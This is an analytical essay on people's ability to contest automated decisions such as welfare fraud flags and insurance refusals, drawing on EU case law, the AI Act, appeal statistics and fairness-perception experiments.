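Contestation is the affected person's own challenge to a decision, through notice, reasons and appeal. For example, a claimant could tell the agency that a €4,000 deposit came from selling her car, which even a well-trained caseworker would otherwise have to work out from a bank statement.

Suppose two agencies use the same fraud system. The first has excellent caseworkers but accepts no appeals. The system flags Dina, who has sold her car, but a caseworker notices the sale and lifts the flag before Dina hears about it. The second agency has ordinary caseworkers and accepts appeals. The system flags Eva, who has also sold her car, and her caseworker misses the sale. But Eva gets a clear letter, sends in the bill of sale and has her money back two days later.

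Dina had the better week, since she never went without money or spent an evening on paperwork. But self-determination requires an effective say, and only Eva had one. Dina depended on a caseworker she could not instruct or question, and if that caseworker had been ill that day, she could have done nothing about the result.

People can govern their own lives without doing everything themselves. Someone can leave her taxes to an accountant, and Maas's rider can let the horse run, without becoming less free. But the client can switch accountants and the rider can turn the horse, while Dina has no such control.

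The word "effective" is more of a problem in Eva's case. If her appeal had taken a year, she could have filled in a form but would have had very little say in the decision. She would also have lost her income, which Dina kept, and with it many of the choices she wanted to make. So contestation counts as self-determination only where it works. A caseworker's protection secures the money a person needs to run her life but gives her no part in the decision. Eva also needed a human, because her appeal succeeded only when somebody with authority read it.

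### Five steps that all have to work

To get her money back, a claimant has to get through five steps:

1. She learns that the agency has made a decision and that a system took part in it.
2. She gets reasons that are specific enough to check.
3. She gets the agency to correct any wrong data.
4. She puts her side to somebody who listens.
5. She reaches someone who can change the result.

A failure at any step can make the others useless. If the agency sends its letter to an online mailbox that she never opens, as happened to many people in Michigan, she misses the deadline, and even an excellent appeals officer never sees her case. If the letter arrives but mentions only an "irregular income pattern", she may send in her payslips, which were never in dispute. If the online form accepts only payslips, she can't mention the car on it, and a sympathetic clerk without authority can't fix the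 problem. If the agency restores her payments but leaves the €4,000 recorded as wages, the system may flag her again next month.

If four in five people got through each of the five steps, whatever happened at the one before, only 33 of 100 wrongly suspended claimants would get their money back. Perfecting the agency's letters alone would raise that number to 41. In reality, the same people probably fail at several steps, because someone who reads the language badly will struggle with the letter, the form and the hearing.

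It is also often unclear whether people can contest the data, the result, or the use of an algorithm at all, according to Pursuit, a University of Melbourne publication. Eva needed only to contest the data. If the system had read her data correctly and flagged her under a rule linking car sales to fraud, she would have had to contest the rule itself, which most appeals officers cannot change.

### Reasons that a person can use

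A dispute over a phone contract has settled much of what European law requires at the second step. A mobile phone company in Austria refused a customer, known as CK, a €10-a-month contract based on an automated credit check by the firm Dun & Bradstreet Austria. CK's credit score was good, according to *Credit reference agencies, consumer profiling and the GDPR* (2025), so the refusal had no obvious explanation.

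An Austrian court found that Dun & Bradstreet had broken the GDPR by not giving CK "meaningful information about the logic involved", or at least by not properly explaining why it couldn't. CK still had no explanation after this judgment, and the court that had to enforce the judgment asked the EU's Court of Justice what the company had to tell her.

The Court of Justice ruled on 27 February 2025 that a company must describe the procedure and principles it actually applied, so that the person can understand which of her data it used and how. According to the Court's press release, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), handing over the algorithm is not enough, because that is not a concise and intelligible explanation. It may be appropriate to tell her how far different data would have changed the result. For example, a benefits agency could tell a claimant that the system would not have flagged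 her without the payment of €4,000 on 3 March, so that she knows what evidence to send.

The ruling also requires a company that invokes trade secrets, as SCHUFA did with OQ, to give the information to a data protection authority or court, which weighs the competing interests and decides how much the person may see. National law may not automatically deny access because a trade secret is at stake.

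The GDPR right that CK used mainly covers solely automated decisions, so a claimant may not be able to rely on it if a caseworker took a meaningful part in suspending her payments. Article 86 of the AI Act could help her, because it covers decisions that a deployer takes "on the basis of the output" of a system, even if a person made the final choice. The current text, in the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 86*, entitles her to clear and meaningful explanations of the system's role in the procedure and of the main elements of the decision. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects, and she must consider that it harms her health, safety or fundamental rights.

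Article 86 applies only to the AI Act's listed high-risk uses, and only where no other EU law already provides the same right. According to a critique published by AlgoSoc, these limits and the existing right in the GDPR may leave Article 86 with little practical effect. A fraud score that follows rules a programmer wrote by hand may not count as AI. An annotated copy of *Article 86* gives 2 August 2026 as the start date, but legislators have since postponed the duties for high-risk systems, so the right may be hard to use before December 2027.

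"Main elements" could mean the payment on 3 March or just "income". BEUC (2026), which represents European consumer organisations, says the explanation must enable people to challenge the decision effectively. This is a sensible test, close to the one the Court of Justice applied in CK's case. But Article 86 entitles the claimant only to an explanation, and does not oblige anyone to consider her reply.

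### The case for a right to contest

Kaminski and Urban (2021), in *The Right to Contest AI*, argue that people should have an individual right to challenge AI decisions. They model this right on due process, the American constitutional guarantee of a fair procedure before the state deprives someone of liberty or property. They also see merit in applying it to decisions by private companies. American proposals at the time relied mostly on system-wide measures such as impact assessments and audits. Kaminski and Urban want the individual right to supplement these measures, because being able to challenge significant decisions is a core principle of the rule of law.

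They acknowledge that some models are so opaque that their results are hard to dispute, and that officials who trust machines too much may be biased against anyone who challenges one. They also acknowledge that hearings cost money, and that deployers often automate to save money.

Officials who hear appeals may be biased, and this is a serious worry because overseers in experiments often followed wrong outputs. But these officials have an advantage over caseworkers who check flags, because claimants bring evidence that the system never had. Appeals also change which cases get reviewed. When most flags are right, a caseworker who reviews all of them can easily do more harm than good. But if mostly people with good grounds appeal, and four in five of the appealed flags are wrong, even an official who lifted flags at random would reduce the number of errors.

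Kaminski and Urban compare existing schemes for settling large numbers of disputes. Two of these show that, even when people can contest, it matters a great deal who has to go without the money or material until the dispute is settled. An American who disputes a credit card charge can withhold the disputed amount while the card company investigates. Under American copyright law, an online platform usually takes material down when someone complains, and the person who posted it has to ask for it back and go without it in the meantime.

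### Who appeals, and who wins

Few agencies publish how often people contest automated decisions. The best recent figures come from Medicare Advantage, the private insurance plans that many older Americans choose instead of the government's Medicare coverage. The plans require advance approval for some treatments, and some insurers use AI to review the requests. However, the figures cover all refusals, including those made without AI.

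In 2024, Medicare Advantage insurers refused 4.1 million prior authorization requests in full or in part, about 7.7% of the total, according to the health research organisation KFF's *Medicare Advantage Insurers Made Nearly 53 Million Prior Authorization Determinations in 2024* (2026). Patients or their doctors appealed against only 11.5% of the refusals, but insurers at least partly reversed their decision in 80.7% of those appeals. So appeals at least partly overturned about nine in every 100 refusals.

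The high success rate does not prove that four in five refusals were wrong. As KFF points out, some of the original requests may have lacked documents that the doctor supplied later. People with strong cases may also be more likely to appeal, so most of the refusals that nobody appealed could have been right.

Trends in appeals suggest that many people who don't appeal an insurer's refusal would win if they did. The share of refusals that people appealed rose from 7.5% in 2019 to 11.5% in 2024, yet more than eight in ten appeals succeeded each year. If the people who didn't appeal in 2019 mostly had weak cases, the success rate should have fallen as more people appealed. The comparison is imperfect because insurers may have been refusing different things by 2024.

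Appeals reversed roughly 380,000 refusals in 2024, while about 3.6 million went unchallenged. If even 11% of the unchallenged refusals would have been reversed on appeal, more wrong refusals stood than appeals corrected. A low appeal rate also gives insurers less reason to be careful. An insurer that wrongly refuses 1,000 treatments, and gives way whenever someone appeals, still avoids paying for about 885 of them.

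KFF's *Prior Authorization Metrics Provide New Insights into Insurer Practices, but Gaps Remain* (2026) reports that in 2025 the six largest Medicare Advantage insurers reversed 67% of the non-urgent refusals that people appealed. It does not report how many people appealed. The 2024 figures included smaller insurers and urgent requests, so the 2025 figure does not show that appeals have become less successful. In 2025, large insurers reversed 47% of appealed refusals in Medicaid managed care, which serves people on low incomes, and 43% in plans sold through the federal insurance marketplace.

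### Whether a human makes a decision feel fairer

Lawmakers sometimes defend human oversight by saying that people want it. Henning and Langenbach (2024), in *Bridging the Human-Automation Fairness Gap*, tested this with 4,250 people in Germany. Participants read about an asylum seeker who wanted to move closer to his sister, a student applying for a master's degree, and a mother who wanted a bilingual daycare place. Each participant then saw the authority's decision letters, which either carried an official's signature or stated that the process was fully automated. The letters gave no reasons, cited only "applicable regulations", stated a general rule, or gave reasons specific to the case.

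Participants rated the human decisions about 0.4 points fairer than the automated ones on a seven-point scale. Giving specific reasons shrank the gap from about 0.5 points to about 0.2. Reasons also affected ratings more than who had decided. Across all three cases, the researchers estimated that participants rated an automated decision with specific reasons 0.5 to 0.6 points fairer than a human decision without reasons.

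*Disentangling Fairness Perceptions in Algorithmic Decision-Making*, by Yurrita, Draws and colleagues (2023), compared the effects of human oversight and the ability to contest a decision. The researchers told 267 people about Kim, whose bank had refused a loan for a house or a holiday. They varied whether the bank explained the refusal, whether a human expert oversaw the process, and whether Kim could contest the result. Participants thought the procedure was clearly fairer when Kim could contest the result. Human oversight made no detectable difference to how fair they thought it was, and in an exploratory analysis it slightly lowered their ratings of how consistent and unbiased the process was.

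Participants did not think Kim had much of a voice, even with an appeal. On a scale from −3 to 3, they rated Kim's voice at −1.8 without an appeal and at −0.8 or −0.7 with one, depending on the type of appeal. A right to object after the bank has decided may seem a poor substitute for being heard beforehand.

Results from other experiments are more favourable to oversight. Hermstrüwer and Langenbach asked about policing, school admissions and refugee placement, and found that people thought machine predictions with a lot of human involvement were fairest and fully automated decisions least fair. The amount of involvement may partly explain why this result differs from that of the loan study. Who the human is may also matter, since Yurrita, Verma and colleagues (2025) found in *Towards Effective Human Intervention in Algorithmic Decision-Making* that people's views depend on how able and honest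 they think the decision-maker is.

People may prefer a human reviewer partly because they hope to influence one. Lyons, Miller and Velloso (2023) found in *Algorithmic Decisions, Desire for Control, and the Preference for Human Review* that the preference is stronger among people who want more control over their lives. This fits both the idea that contesting decisions serves self-determination and Huq's fear that persuasive people will talk reviewers into changing correct decisions.

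None of these ratings measures autonomy. In the German experiment, the reference to "applicable regulations" raised fairness ratings by 0.3 to 0.4 points, although it gave people no information they could use. An agency could therefore make its decisions feel fairer without giving claimants any more power. Most participants were also judging a stranger's case, and outsiders may misjudge what claimants think. The Max Planck Society's *Automatically disadvantaged?* (2025) describes surveys of more than 3,200 people in the United States and Britain. Benefit recipients were more sceptical of AI decisions than non-recipients, who overestimated recipients' trust in AI even when paid for accurate guesses.

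### People who cannot appeal, and appeals that come too late

A right to contest helps only those who use it. A claimant who is ill, reads the language poorly or fears the agency is less likely to appeal than a confident graduate, and she probably needs the money more. American due process recognises this problem in principle. *Challenging the Machine*, on government uses of AI, describes a chance to challenge decisions that is "tailored to the capacities and circumstances of those who are to be heard". For a claimant who reads the language poorly, that could mean a phone call in her own language.

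**Automatic review** spares patients some of the work of appealing. When a Medicare Advantage insurer rejects an appeal, the case goes to an independent reviewer without the patient having to ask again. Medicaid managed care and the marketplace plans have no such rule. The health department's inspector general has suggested that the prospect of outside review makes Medicare Advantage insurers more careful with appeals, which may help explain why they reverse more refusals. But it can't be the whole explanation, because UnitedHealth reversed 81% of appealed refusals in Medicaid managed care, which has no automatic outside review.

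This kind of review starts only after a first appeal, so it doesn't help the large majority who never make one. A benefits agency could instead send every suspension to an outside reviewer. In the earlier example, the caseworker suspends 220 of the 400 flagged claimants, so spending 15 minutes on each file would take 55 hours. Reviewing every suspension would protect people who cannot appeal, but they would be in Dina's position unless the reviewer also asked for their side of the story.

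Appeals also tend to come after the damage is done. A claimant may lose her flat in April and win her appeal in June. The obvious remedy is to postpone the decision's effect until the appeal is over. The US Supreme Court took this approach in *Goldberg v. Kelly* (1970), holding that New York City had to offer a hearing before it ended someone's welfare benefits.

Postponement costs money. If all 220 suspended claimants appealed, each received €200 a week and an appeal took four weeks, the agency would pay €80,000 to the 100 people who are entitled to it and €96,000 to the 120 who are not. It might recover part of the €96,000 later, but a family that loses its home cannot easily get it back. Guaranteed payments would encourage some people to appeal without good grounds, but the agency could limit the cost by deciding quickly.

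This remedy works only for people who already have what the decision would take away. A patient waiting for her first treatment gains nothing if the insurer postpones its refusal, and a rejected job applicant cannot ask the employer to keep the post empty for months. They need a fast answer, or a chance to make their case before the decision is made. *Do job seekers value procedure in AI hiring only for error correction?* considers another possibility, an opt-out that lets applicants have a human assess them from the start. Applicants would have to know about the automated system in advance to use the opt-out.

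**Collective complaints** can help people who never complain themselves. Suppose the system has mistaken car sales for wages in 200 cases. If claimants appealed as rarely as Medicare Advantage patients do, 23 would appeal, and an agency that treated each appeal separately would not repay the other 177. In response to a collective complaint, a court or regulator could make the agency search for every affected case and repay them all. *Recommendations for Government Development and Use of Advanced Automated Systems* (Landau, Dempsey and colleagues, 2024) notes that individual challenges can reveal such systemic errors if someone at the agency keeps track of the challenges.

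Collective action led to Michigan's promise to involve a human in fraud findings and to Uber's fine in the Netherlands, but both took years. A claimant who joins such a case shares control of it with many other people, and the organisation running it may decide that car sales are too rare to pursue.
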